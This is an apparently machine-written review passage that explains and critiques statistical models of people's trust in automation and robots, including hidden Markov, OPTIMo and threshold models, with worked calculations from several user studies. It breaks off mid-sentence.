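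Modellers use only two states partly for practical reasons. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) explains that the number of states is limited by the data needed to fit the model and the computing needed to find the best actions for the aid. It suggests difference equations as a possible way around both limits. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) lists ten earlier models of people's mental states while using automation, and the three that are POMDPs all have discrete states. Its own model instead uses continuous levels with random variation confined to a fixed range, because probabilistic models need so much data.

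Researchers who use discrete-state models usually get enough data by pooling many people and assuming the same probabilities apply to all of them. The model's estimates for two people then differ only if they have made different choices or seen the aid do different things.

### Armour advice from a robot

Akash and colleagues collected the data for their 2020 model with an online game in which a robot advised people which armour to wear. Each participant searched 15 buildings in each of three missions and tried to finish as fast as possible. On average, half the buildings contained gunmen. A search in heavy armour took about 7 seconds and was always safe. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, but a participant who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds recovering from injury.

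The robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. It was right 70 per cent of the time, and its errors were equally likely to be misses and false alarms. Participants didn't know how often it failed. In each mission it had a different level of transparency, meaning how much information it showed about its recommendation:

- *Low*: whether it had detected gunmen, and which armour it recommended.
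- *Medium*: the same, plus a bar showing how much danger its sensor had registered.
- *High*: all of this, plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

The order of the three missions was random. Of the 221 people who completed the study, the researchers removed 25 who took more than about 40 seconds over any response, because they suspected these people were not paying attention. The remaining 196 made 8,820 choices.

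The researchers modelled these choices with a POMDP, because a simpler Markov decision process includes the aid's actions but treats trust as visible. The trust part of the model has these components:

- *State*: trust is high or low.
- *Input*: the present recommendation (light or heavy armour), the last experience (the robot's previous recommendation was right or wrong) and the transparency level. These make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.
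- *Observation*: whether the participant complies with the recommendation.

At each building, the probability that trust moves to a given state depends on its current state and the combination of inputs. The probability that the participant then agrees with the robot depends only on the new state. Trust can therefore change as soon as the participant sees the robot's recommendation, before they answer.

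Nobody recorded the trust states, so the researchers could not simply count how often people moved between them. They used an extended version of the Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models, which works in four steps:

1. Start with guesses for all the probabilities.
2. For each building, calculate how likely it is that the participant was in high trust, given all of their answers in that mission, including later ones.
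3. Use the results as fractional counts. For example, if participants were in high trust the equivalent of 200 times before a certain combination, and in 180 of those cases they stayed there, the new probability of staying is 0.9.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities until the recorded answers stop becoming more probable.

In the fitted model, a participant starts in high trust with probability 0.8714. Akash and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that people often trust automation before they have used it. People in high trust agree with the robot 97.87 per cent of the time, and people in low trust disagree 99.71 per cent of the time.

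### Risky and safe recommendations

The probabilities of moving between states depended strongly on the type of recommendation. Following wrong advice to wear heavy armour added only 4 seconds, while following wrong advice to wear light armour added 20. For heavy-armour recommendations, the probability of moving to high trust was above 91 per cent. For light-armour recommendations, participants were less likely to move to high trust and less likely to stay there.

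Akash and colleagues interpret the high values for heavy armour as over-trust, since the robot was wrong three times in ten, and as a sign that participants were cautious. Caution alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose a participant knows that the robot is right 70 per cent of the time and has no other information. When it recommends light armour, the expected times are:

light armour: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds
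heavy armour: 7 seconds

Heavy armour is the better choice here, especially when the robot recommends it. Light armour would be worthwhile only if the robot were right more than 80 per cent of the time when recommending it. The fastest strategy is therefore to accept every recommendation of heavy armour and refuse every recommendation of light armour. Someone who did this could hold the same opinion of the robot throughout, but the model would represent them as gaining and losing trust from one building to the next. This is one reason to ask whether the model's trust state is anything more than compliance.

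The effect of transparency depended on the robot's recommendation and whether it followed an error. Except when the robot recommended heavy armour after an error, high transparency was the level most likely to turn high trust into low, and low transparency was the least likely to turn low trust into high. But low transparency could be the best at keeping trust high when the robot recommended light armour after being right.

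The researchers attribute the losses under high transparency to the thermal images, which they say helped participants recognize wrong recommendations. This helps the participant but need not change their attitude to the robot. A person who sees a gunman in an image and rejects the robot's recommendation of light armour may still think that the robot is usually right. But in the model, a person with high trust disagrees with the robot only 2 per cent of the time, so the rejection will nearly always be represented as low trust.

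The full model also has a workload state, which the researchers inferred from response times. Low workload corresponds to an average response time of about 0.7 seconds and high workload to about 3 seconds. To keep the model small, they assumed that trust affects only compliance, that workload affects only response time, and that neither state influences the other, though they acknowledge that trust and workload may be linked.

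### How one answer changes the belief

This example updates the probability that a participant's trust is high. The initial probability and the response probabilities come from the fitted model, but the transition probabilities are illustrative. High trust stays high with probability 0.9, and low trust becomes high with probability 0.4.

The first step predicts the state after the participant sees the recommendation:

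0.8714 × 0.9 + 0.1286 × 0.4 = 0.8357

The belief is now about 0.836, and the probability of low trust is 0.1643. Suppose the participant disagrees. The second step multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of disagreement in that state:

high trust and disagrees: 0.8357 × 0.0213 = 0.0178
low trust and disagrees: 0.1643 × 0.9971 = 0.1638

The new belief is the share of the total that comes from high trust:

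0.0178 / (0.0178 + 0.1638) = 0.098

One refusal has reduced the belief from 0.836 to 0.098. Had the participant agreed, it would have risen to 0.999.

The effect of the refusal is also short-lived. With the same transition probabilities, the belief rises to 0.449 before the participant answers at the next building, and to 0.996 if they agree there. Because each state almost always produces the same answer, the belief is close to 0 or 1 after each response, and earlier responses matter very little. Before the next response, the belief is further from these extremes, and the model's prediction depends mainly on the last answer and the transition probabilities for the new combination.

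### Trust combined with self-confidence

A person may refuse help because they distrust the aid or because they are confident that they can manage alone. Williams and colleagues built a model with separate states for trust and self-confidence, each of which can be high or low. They collected data with an online game in which players steered a penguin past six obstacles as quickly as they could.

Before each of ten rounds, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant" that multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5. Whether it helped depended on the player. Someone who tended to oversteer might benefit from a low factor that would hinder a better player. After five rounds, the researchers changed the factor to provoke changes in trust. Players rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100 after every round. The researchers kept 340 of the 367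 players and removed the rest, who seemed to have dragged the penguin across the screen without trying to avoid anything.

The model's inputs are the change in collisions since the previous round (fewer, the same or more), the change in completion time (shorter or longer) and the range of the assistant's factor (low, medium or high). This gives 18 combinations. The probabilities of moving between trust states and between self-confidence states both depend on trust and self-confidence. The observations are whether the player used the assistant and whether they rated their self-confidence as high or low. The researchers did not use trust ratings to fit the model, so they could use the ratings to test it.

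Fitting a model with hidden states doesn't reveal what the states mean. In her master's thesis, *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, Williams solved this problem by letting reliance depend on both trust and self-confidence, while the self-confidence rating depended only on self-confidence. The states that usually produce high ratings are therefore those with high self-confidence. Williams then used the known link between trust and reliance to decide which states represented high trust.

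The fitted model has these probabilities of using the assistant:

| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-confidence | 51.4% | 50.2% |
| High self-confidence | 10.5% | 89.2% |

The trust state nearly determines whether players with high self-confidence use the assistant, but it makes practically no difference for players with low self-confidence.

This pattern contradicts the rule that people rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Under that rule, players with high trust and low self-confidence should use the assistant most, but they use it only half the time, far less often than players who are high on both. Players who rated both their trust and their self-confidence as high also used the assistant often, which provides some support that doesn't depend on hidden states.

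However, the game may not be a fair test of the rule. Lee and Moray studied operators who chose between automatic and manual control, so using one meant giving up the other. The penguin's assistant never took control, so high self-confidence was a weaker reason to switch it off.

In the low self-confidence row, reliance is nearly the same in both trust states and slightly lower in the one labeled high trust, so reliance can't show which state is high trust. The data can distinguish these two states only through what players do in later rounds.

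Some of the fitted transitions from low trust and low self-confidence are hard to believe. With the assistant's factor in the low range, players moved to high trust with probability 0.998 if they had fewer collisions and a shorter time, and with the same probability if both measures got worse. If they had fewer collisions but a longer time, the probability was 0.004. Williams and colleagues explain such patterns by attribution, the process by which players decide whether they or the assistant caused a result. For example, players with little self-confidence may blame themselves for a bad round and put more trust in the assistant. Attribution may well matter, but the weak distinction between the two states could also produce extreme values.

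Self-confidence appears to protect trust in some situations. When both measures got worse with the factor in the high range, players with high trust kept it with probability 0.965 if their self-confidence was high and 0.003 if it was low. These values come from the researchers' table of results, but in their discussion they describe trust as very likely to fall in this situation whatever the player's self-confidence.

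### How well the self-confidence model predicts

Williams and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a genetic algorithm, which keeps many candidate sets of probabilities and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. They chose it over the Baum-Welch algorithm because Baum-Welch can stop at probabilities that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall. Runs from different random starting points gave nearly identical results, which makes a poor stopping point less likely but doesn't show that the model is right.

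To check for overfitting, they split the players into random halves five times, fitted the model to each half and tested it on the other. The log-likelihood of the test half averaged −1,770.9. Doubling this gives about −3,542 for all 340 players, 3 per cent worse than the −3,446 of the model fitted to all of them. Despite its 152 parameters, the model therefore seems to predict new players of the same game almost as well as those it was fitted to.

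The researchers also measured how well the model separates high from low cases, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For trust, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of high reported trust than to a randomly chosen case of low reported trust. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The results were:

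- 0.69 for trust
- 0.62 for self-confidence
- 0.72 for use of the assistant

The score for trust is encouraging because the researchers did not use the trust ratings to fit the model, but it is still modest. In about three of ten such pairs, the model gives the higher score to the wrong case. The score for self-confidence is lower, even though the researchers did use those ratings to fit the model.

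For comparison, they predicted use of the assistant from the difference between each player's trust and self-confidence ratings, which gave an AUC of 0.58. The full model's advantage could come from linking trust with self-confidence, using the player's history or allowing for chance. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the scores alone. They also scored the model on the same players they had fitted it to, while the simple rule needed no fitting, so the model's advantage may be a little smaller on new players.

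The inputs record only changes in performance, so a skilled player and a poor player who both improve slightly look the same, although one may need the assistant much more than the other. The researchers tried using absolute performance instead, but that version predicted less well. They left out a version with both because it would have needed many more parameters.

### Robots that ask for help

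Many trust models, including the armour model, use a hidden state that researchers call trust because it predicts compliance or reliance. Mangalindan and colleagues (2024) tested this interpretation with a hidden Markov model with inputs, comparing its hidden state with trust ratings.

College students supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from shelves. The robot could try to collect an object itself or ask the supervisor to collect it by remote control. If the robot tried, the supervisor could let it continue or interrupt. Its attempts succeeded 97 per cent of the time on easy objects and 75 per cent on difficult ones, which had obstacles in the way. The researchers fitted the model to data from 33 students, who completed 71 trials each, after excluding six who had checked their phones or failed to follow instructions.

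The estimated probability of high trust at the start was 0.82, close to the values in the armour and penguin studies. On difficult objects, supervisors let the robot continue with probability 0.94 when their trust was high and 0.43 when it was low. On easy objects the probabilities were 1 and 0.97, so a supervisor's behaviour there was almost no evidence of their trust.

With these probabilities, the belief changes much less than in the armour model. If the belief is 0.836 and the supervisor interrupts on a difficult object, Bayes' rule reduces it to 0.35, rather than the armour model's 0.098. If the supervisor lets the robot continue on an easy object, the belief rises only to 0.84.

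The effect of success also depended on difficulty. Low trust became high with probability 0.64 after the robot collected a difficult object, but never after it collected an easy one. When the robot asked for help with a difficult object, low trust became high with probability 0.13. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that supervisors saw the request as a sign of caution.

The evidence for that last effect is weak. The 0.13 had an estimated uncertainty of 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. The estimates were generally much less certain for low trust than for high trust, because supervisors were seldom in low trust. The largest uncertainty, 0.56, was for the chance of regaining trust after a failure on an easy object. At the experiment's success rates, the 33 students together would have seen only about 37 such failures, most of them while in high trust. A two-state model may need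 a large experiment if one of the states is rare.

### Robots that explain, apologize or deny

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, used the same type of model to study what a robot should say after a failure. Participants played a hospital worker who had to count medicines and get them to patients' rooms. In each of 60 trials, they either sent a robot or drove one by remote control, and then did a counting task. Robots succeeded in 75 per cent of the deliveries that they made alone. After a failure, the robot gave one of four messages:

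- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, which also described what staff were doing to fix the problem
- an apology and a promise that the mistake would not happen again
- a denial, such as that someone had given it the wrong room information

The researchers recruited 19 people online and excluded three who did not seem to take the task seriously. When their trust was high, the remaining 16 participants sent the robot with probability 1 for deliveries to one room and 0.91 for deliveries to several. When their trust was low, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.46. People with low trust in this model are therefore about equally likely to send the robot or not, whereas in the armour model they are almost certain to refuse.

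The fitted model had these transition probabilities:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot fails, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot fails, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Robot fails, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Robot fails, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Person drives the robot | 0.14 | 0 |

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that long explanations are best for repairing trust and denials are best for preserving it, but they advise against untrue denials.

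The message that is best at repairing trust isn't necessarily best overall. Suppose that all deliveries are to one room and the robot always gives a long explanation when it fails. A person in low trust sends the robot 51 per cent of the time, and may then gain trust after a success or after a failure with an explanation:

chance of gaining trust: 0.51 × (0.75 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.10) = 0.093
chance of losing trust: 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065

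In the long run, the person spends 0.093 / (0.093 + 0.065), or 59 per cent, of trials in high trust. The same calculation gives 65 per cent for short explanations, 73 per cent for denials and 51 per cent for apologies with promises. Short explanations do better than long ones because they preserve high trust more often, and successful deliveries restore most of the lost trust.

The data are too few to establish this order. The 16 participants completed 960 trials. Even if they had sent the robot every time, they would have seen about 240 failures, or 60 for each message if the messages were equally common. Chance could easily account for the difference between 0.74 and 0.83. The value of 0.14 for driving the robot is also uncertain, because people in high trust rarely chose to drive. Each trial also introduced a robot with a different name, so the model describes how one robot's failure and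 message affect trust in the next robot. The effect on trust in the same robot could be stronger.

The scoring also makes high trust harder to interpret. Participants gained 50 points if the robot succeeded, lost 100 if it failed and gained 30 if they drove it themselves. Sending a robot that succeeds 75 per cent of the time earns 12.5 points on average, so driving was the better choice in every trial. The robot would have had to succeed at least 87 per cent of the time for sending it to be better. A participant who worked this out and chose to drive would appear distrustful in the model, even if they were only trying to maximise their score. This may also have contributed to the high initial probability of low trust, 0.94, which the researchers attribute to the participants' age and to failures during practice.

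### Comparing the hidden state with trust ratings

In the delivery experiment, participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 after each trial. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted the model without these ratings and then compared them with the belief in high trust. They left out one person who had given the same rating every time, and averaged both the ratings and the belief over groups of three trials. The median belief rose with the rating and approximately followed an S-shaped curve:

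belief = 0.9642 / (1 + e^(−0.8267 × (rating − 4.911)))

The curve gives a belief of 0.16 for a rating of 3, 0.50 for a rating of 5 and 0.82 for a rating of 7. The model's belief was therefore related to the trust people reported, even though the model was fitted only to choices and events. Mangalindan and colleagues found a similar curve in the shelf experiment, where students rated their trust from 0 to 10 after the robot cleared each shelf.

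Both studies describe the hidden state as "isomorphic" to reported trust, which is too strong. The curves connect medians, and in the shelf experiment the beliefs varied widely among students who gave the same middling rating. No student in that experiment chose a rating below 3, so the lower end of the scale remains untested. The relation supports calling the state trust, but it doesn't mean a researcher can infer one person's rating from the belief.

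The curves also show that the same rating can correspond to different probabilities of high trust in different experiments. At the middle of the scale, the belief that trust is high is about 0.60 for the delivery robot and 0.81 for the shelf robot. These values differ because each model divides people into high and low trust according to how they behaved in its own task.

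## Models that combine continuous trust with discrete choices

Someone whose trust in an aid falls from 0.9 to 0.8 may keep following its advice as before. Two-state models can't represent this small change in trust, and difference equations often omit the individual choice, so Jeevanandam and Jain argue for combining continuous trust with yes-or-no reliance. Of the seven earlier models they compare, three treat trust and reliance as continuous and two treat both as discrete. Only OPTIMo, a model of trust in robots, and Gao and Lee's model, which has a threshold for switching, combine continuous trust with discrete reliance.

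The same kind of task can suit either a continuous or a discrete model of trust. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) used a linear system to model supervisors' trust and engagement while a robot collected objects. In the same year, Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a two-state model to a similar task.

The rule that turns trust into a choice can be a threshold or a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability:

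chance of relying = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = steepness × (trust − midpoint)

With a midpoint of 0.7 and a steepness of 20, the chance of relying on the aid is 12 per cent when trust is 0.6 and 88 per cent when it is 0.8. With a steepness of 200, the chance rises from 2 to 98 per cent as trust goes from 0.68 to 0.72, which is practically a threshold.

### Inferring trust from interventions

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, in 2015. It estimates how much a supervisor trusts a robot that works alone until the supervisor takes over. Xu's *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016) describes the model's equations and tests in full.

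OPTIMo divides time into short windows, such as 3 seconds, and updates trust in each one:

next T = T + bias + w1 × p + w2 × (change in p) + random variation

Trust, T, lies between 0 and 1, and p is the robot's performance, from 0 for failure to 1 for success. The random variation follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, cut off at the ends of the trust scale. Xu fitted the coefficients separately for each person. One participant had a bias of −0.0089, a w1 of 0.0153 and a w2 of 0.0029, which give these average changes per window:

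- robot keeps working: +0.0064
- robot starts to fail: −0.0118
- robot keeps failing: −0.0089
- robot starts working again: +0.0093

For this participant, a window of continued failure lowers trust about 1.4 times as much as a window of continued success raises it. The w2 term makes trust drop faster when a failure begins, but the robot's recovery cancels that extra drop.

In the update equation, this participant's gains and losses in trust balance when the robot's performance averages 0.58. Trust drifts to the top of the scale if the robot does better than that and to the bottom if it does worse, because nothing in the equation makes trust settle at a middle level. If the robot never failed, trust would rise from 0.5 to 1 in about four minutes. In Yang and colleagues' picture-memory experiment, by contrast, average trust ended between these extremes for all three aids. OPTIMo therefore depends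 on evidence from the supervisor to correct the drift.

The main evidence is whether the supervisor intervenes. The chance of an intervention is a sigmoid, and for the same participant the number that goes into it is:

x = 131.2 − 157.1 × T − 9,887 × (latest change in T) + 83.84 × e

Here e is 1 if the supervisor has a reason to intervene that is unrelated to trust, such as steering the robot towards a new target, and 0 otherwise. When trust is steady and e is 0, the chance of an intervention is 99.6 per cent at a trust level of 0.80 and 0.4 per cent at 0.87. The curve is so steep that it works like a threshold at about 0.84.

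The latest change in trust moves this threshold. If trust is rising by 0.0064 per window, the threshold is only about 0.43. If trust has just fallen by 0.004, an intervention is nearly certain even when trust is close to 1. The participant could make opposite choices at the same trust level, depending on whether trust was rising or falling. When e is 1, an intervention is nearly certain at every trust level, so in OPTIMo that intervention doesn't count as a sign of distrust. This requires someone to record the other reasons for taking over.

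OPTIMo can also use ratings and button presses that report whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It stores its estimate of trust as a histogram, with a probability for each of 300 narrow ranges. It updates these probabilities in the same two steps as a two-state model, so the computer program is in effect a hidden Markov model with 300 ordered states. Xu found that predictions were worse and less stable with 150 or fewer ranges, probably because a typical change in trust was smaller than one range.

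A histogram can have two peaks, for example when the robot keeps failing but the supervisor keeps reporting a gain in trust. A standard Kalman filter can't represent two peaks, because its estimate is always a single bell curve.

### How accurately OPTIMo predicts trust

Xu tested OPTIMo with data from 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone in 2014. The drone followed features such as a highway, a forest path and a coastline, and participants could take over by pushing a stick on a gamepad. They rated their trust after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and predicted their ratings in the last five. The average RMSE was 0.16 with 3-second windows and 0.12 with one window per session. For the participant whose coefficients appear above, the RMSE was 0.09 and the model predicted interventions correctly in 72 per cent of windows.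 The 72 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how often this person intervened.

The last five sessions repeated the routes of the first five, and the model could use interventions and button presses from the sessions whose ratings it was predicting. The test therefore measures how well OPTIMo tracks a known person on a familiar task, which is easier than forecasting trust.

For comparison, Xu fitted an equation of Lee and Moray's type to the same data. Fitted to each person separately, using only the drone's own record of its failures, the equation had an average RMSE of 0.32. When Xu pooled all the participants and added an outside measure of the drone's performance, the RMSE fell to 0.14, slightly better than OPTIMo with 3-second windows. Five ratings are very few to fit a separate equation to each person, so OPTIMo's advantage over the individual equations may come largely from the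 extra evidence it uses.

The experiment also supports keeping trust separate from behaviour. When participants repeated the same routes, their trust ratings changed, but their rate of intervention didn't change significantly. A model that inferred trust only from interventions would probably have missed this change.

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that neither OPTIMo nor its experiment takes risk into account. A supervisor may tolerate a mistake by a simulated drone but take over immediately if the same mistake could injure someone.

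### Seven trust levels in a POMDP

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a route planner for automated cars that includes risk. On each stretch of road, the car may meet a pedestrian who is crossing, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The planner is a POMDP, like Chen and colleagues' earlier model of a robot that clears a table with a person. The planner chooses a route by predicting how the driver's trust will change and when the driver will take over.

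The researchers collected data from 100 people online. Each participant watched nine videos of a car approaching an incident and decided each time whether to take over. The next video showed either the car or a human driver handling the incident, depending on the participant's choice. Participants then answered four questions about their trust, and the researchers averaged the answers into a rating from 1 to 7. They modelled the change in trust with a linear equation:

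next T = α × T + β + random variation

The equation has different coefficients for each of the six combinations of incident and takeover decision. A POMDP with discrete trust levels needs transition probabilities, so the researchers converted the equation into six tables. Each table gives the probability of moving from any of the seven trust levels to any other.

This example shows one way to do the conversion. Suppose α is 0.8, β is 1.2 and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5. A driver whose trust is 4 has an average next trust of 4.4. If the planner rounds trust to the nearest whole number, the chances are:

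- trust falls to 3: 4 per cent
- trust stays at 4: 54 per cent
- trust rises to 5: 41 per cent
- trust rises to 6: 1 per cent

A POMDP therefore doesn't have to divide trust into just high and low, and the linear equation reduces the data that the extra levels require. Six tables with seven levels contain 252 probabilities that can vary freely, but with a linear equation for each table, the researchers had to estimate at most 18 numbers. However, the equation restricts how trust can change. Unlike a table fitted freely to the data, it can't describe drivers who usually stay at 6 but sometimes drop straight to 2.

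In the fitted tables, trust was more likely to rise if the participant left the car in control, and tended to stay the same or fall if they took over. Taking over didn't necessarily cause this difference, since participants chose whether to take over, and those who did may have been more suspicious to begin with. The researchers left out crashes and near-crashes for ethical reasons, so the car handled every incident safely and the data can't show how trust responds to a failure.

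### Turning seven levels into a takeover decision

Sheng and colleagues treat the takeover decision as a gamble. The driver has some confidence, b, that the car will handle the incident, and b rises with trust along a sigmoid. The value of leaving the car in control is:

value = b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure

The rewards for success and failure are 3 and −9 for a pedestrian, 2 and −6 for an obstacle, and 1 and 0 for a truck. A second sigmoid turns the value into the chance that the driver leaves the car in control rather than taking over. If the driver's confidence b is 0.9 as the car approaches a pedestrian, the value is 1.8 and the chance of a takeover is 14 per cent. If b is 0.6, the value is −1.8 and the chance rises to 86 per cent. A fairly small loss of confidence can therefore change the likely choice when the stakes are high.

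This rule fitted the online decisions better than one in which confidence depended only on the type of incident, with a log-likelihood of −359 compared with −447. Over 900 decisions, the rule with trust typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 67 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the simpler rule. Some of this improvement may reflect lasting differences between people, because a participant who always reported low trust and always took over would make the rule with trust fit better even if their trust never changed.

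The researchers then tested two routes with 22 people in a driving simulator. Both routes had the same three incidents and one empty stretch of road. The planner that included trust put the truck first and the pedestrian last, while the planner without trust put the pedestrian first and the truck last. The 11 people on the trust-based route earned significantly higher rewards. Since the car never failed and manual driving earned nothing, the higher rewards mean that these participants took over less often, not that their trip was safer.

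The takeover rule also overestimated how often people in the simulator would take over for oncoming trucks. The value of letting the car deal with a truck can't exceed 1, so the predicted chance of a takeover can't be lower than 27 per cent. At that rate, about six of the 22 participants would have taken over, but none did. The model did correctly predict that people would take over most often for pedestrians and least often for trucks.

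### Different coefficients for good and poor performance

The route planner changes its coefficients according to the incident and the driver's decision. The model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, published in October 2025, changes them according to how well the automation is doing:

next T = A × T + B × P + G

P is recent performance compared with a benchmark from the session so far, and A, B and G depend on the current mode. Engineers call this a switched linear model. Its six modes combine performance above or below the benchmark with trust near the bottom, in the middle or near the top of the scale. The middle range runs from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, so two of the modes describe nearly all changes in trust and the other four mainly keep trust within bounds.

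The 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots that searched for 30 survivors. They could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They set this with a slider, so their decision was continuous, and the model's discrete part is the switch between coefficients. Participants reported changes in trust in steps of 5 percentage points, and the simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds.

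The researchers fitted a model to each person and grouped people by the value of A in the two main modes. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust changes. They found three patterns:

| Pattern | Share of people | A, poor performance | A, good performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 |

These shares match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the grouping seems to leave out two participants. In the pessimistic group, trust moves 1.2 per cent of the way to its eventual level in each step of poor performance, but only 0.3 per cent in each step of good performance. The researchers describe this trust as quick to lose and slow to gain. In the optimistic group, trust changes faster during good performance.

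The labels fit less well once the other coefficients are included. In the pessimistic group's equation for poor performance, G is 0.932 percentage points. The A and G terms together lower trust by about 0.15 points per step when it is at 90 per cent, but raise it by about 0.2 points when it is at 60 per cent. B is also negative for this group, so worse performance adds to the rise. The equation therefore describes pessimism only when trust is already high, and the negative B suggests that something other than the measured performance was driving the group's ratings.

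To test the models, the researchers fitted them to the first full session and predicted trust in the second. The single model for everyone had the largest maximum error. The pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller maximum errors than the individual models. The researchers attribute this to overfitting in the individual models, since some people reacted differently in the two sessions. However, if they scored each group model only on its own members, the comparison favoured the group models, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among about fifty. A system that used the group models would also need some data from a new user to tell which group they belonged to.

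### Thresholds for trust, risk and workload

In December 2025, Jeevanandam and Jain published their own combined model, which has only 12 parameters. Trust, perceived risk (R) and mental workload (W) each have their own difference equation. The one for trust is:

next T = a × T + b × d + c

The input d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The three equations have nine coefficients, and the other three parameters are thresholds. A driver uses the automation if at least one of these conditions holds:

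- trust is above its threshold
- perceived risk is below its threshold
- workload is above its threshold

The driver takes over only when none of the conditions on trust, risk and workload holds. Suppose a driver's trust starts at 0.8, the trust threshold is 0.7, and the risk and workload conditions are never met. With a = 0.98, b = −0.01, c = 0.016 and one step per second, trust falls gradually in a construction zone. After 12 seconds it drops below the threshold and the driver abruptly takes over. If the zone ends after 30 seconds, trust has fallen to 0.57. It then recovers gradually, and the driver switches the automation back on 41 seconds after the zone ends.

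The same trust rating can also lead to different choices because drivers have different thresholds. A driver whose trust is 0.6 would use the automation if their threshold were 0.3, but not if it were 0.7. Unlike Gao and Lee, Jeevanandam and Jain use the same threshold for turning the automation on and off, so a driver whose trust fluctuates around it would keep switching.

When the researchers fitted the model to the whole drive, the RMSE was at most 0.1 for trust, risk and workload in 9 of the 16 participants. The model predicted reliance correctly more than 80 per cent of the time for 13 participants. Seven participants met both standards.

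The results for reliance are weaker than they look. Four drivers' predicted trust, risk and workload never crossed a threshold, so the model predicted that they would never change mode. Three of these drivers are among the 13 successes, with accuracies of 90, 100 and 100 per cent, but for them the model did no better than a rule that repeats the driver's initial choice. Among the other 12 drivers, trust crossed its threshold for nine, perceived risk for five and workload for one. Three of these 12 drivers changed mode because of risk alone, so a model based only on trust would have explained their choices incorrectly.

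### Predicting the second half of a drive

For the seven drivers who met both standards, Jeevanandam and Jain refitted the model using only the first half of the drive and predicted the second half. Only one driver still had an RMSE of at most 0.1 for all three quantities. Reliance accuracy was above 80 per cent for four drivers, but for the other three it was 67, 41 and 36 per cent, the last two below the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss.

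These results may still be too favourable, because the researchers chose seven drivers whose whole drives the model had fitted well, including the halves it now had to predict. One reason for the poor predictions is that some people's ratings hardly changed in the first half. One driver reported the same workload throughout that half, so the data contained no information about how construction zones affected that driver's workload. More varied driving might help, though it would weaken the claim that a few minutes of data are enough.

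The approach is still attractive because its best results came from little data. For one driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half from seven sets of ratings and about five minutes of behaviour.

In their 2026 study of 20 drivers, Jeevanandam and Jain replaced the strict thresholds with probabilities. They divided the combinations of trust, risk and workload into regions, with a constant probability of reliance in each region. For example, a driver might use the automation with probability 0.95 when trust is above 0.7 and with probability 0.2 when it is lower. These probabilities work like the emission probabilities of a two-state model, but trust can take any value within each region.

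The newer model also corrects its estimates during the drive. It keeps a range of possible trust levels instead of a probability for each level. If the equation allows trust between 0.52 and 0.72, and the driver's latest rating is compatible with trust between 0.55 and 0.75, the new range is 0.55 to 0.72. For most participants, the ranges were consistent with at least 75 per cent of the test data, although a range can be consistent with the data simply because it is wide.

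In a stricter test, the new method predicted reliance 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds ahead better than a model without corrections. It also did better than a particle filter, which tracks many simulated guesses about the driver's state, and its advantage was clearer at the longer intervals.

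## Does trust move gradually or in jumps?

In a difference equation, a person's trust changes a little after each case, while in a two-state model it stays the same until it switches. Both can give exactly the same average for a group, even though they seem to describe individuals in opposite ways.

### How jumps produce a smooth average

Suppose that many people use the same aid and that each person's trust is either high or low. Let p(k) be the chance that a person is in high trust at case k. In a large group, it is also the share of people in high trust. A person in high trust stays there with probability r, and a person in low trust moves up with probability q. The people in high trust at the next case are those who stayed and those who moved up:

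p(k+1) = r × p(k) + q × (1 − p(k))

Collecting the terms in p(k) gives:

p(k+1) = q + (r − q) × p(k)

This is a difference equation. If r is 0.9, q is 0.4 and everyone starts in low trust, the share in high trust is 0.4 after one case, then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, and it tends towards 0.8. The distance to 0.8 halves each time because r − q is 0.5. The share changes gradually, but each person is always in either low or high trust and jumps between them. These jumps continue after the share has settled. In a group of 100, about 8 of the 80 people in high trust move to low trust at each case, and about 8 of the 20 in low trust move to high trust.

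The averages alone are equally consistent with each person's trust moving half the remaining distance to 0.8 after each case.

The probabilities r and q usually depend on what the aid did, so the coefficients of the equation change from case to case, as they do in the switched model of continuous trust in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*. The translation also works in the other direction. Take a difference equation in which right advice closes 5 per cent of the gap between trust and 1, and wrong advice removes 15 per cent of trust. It gives the same averages as a two-state model with these probabilities:

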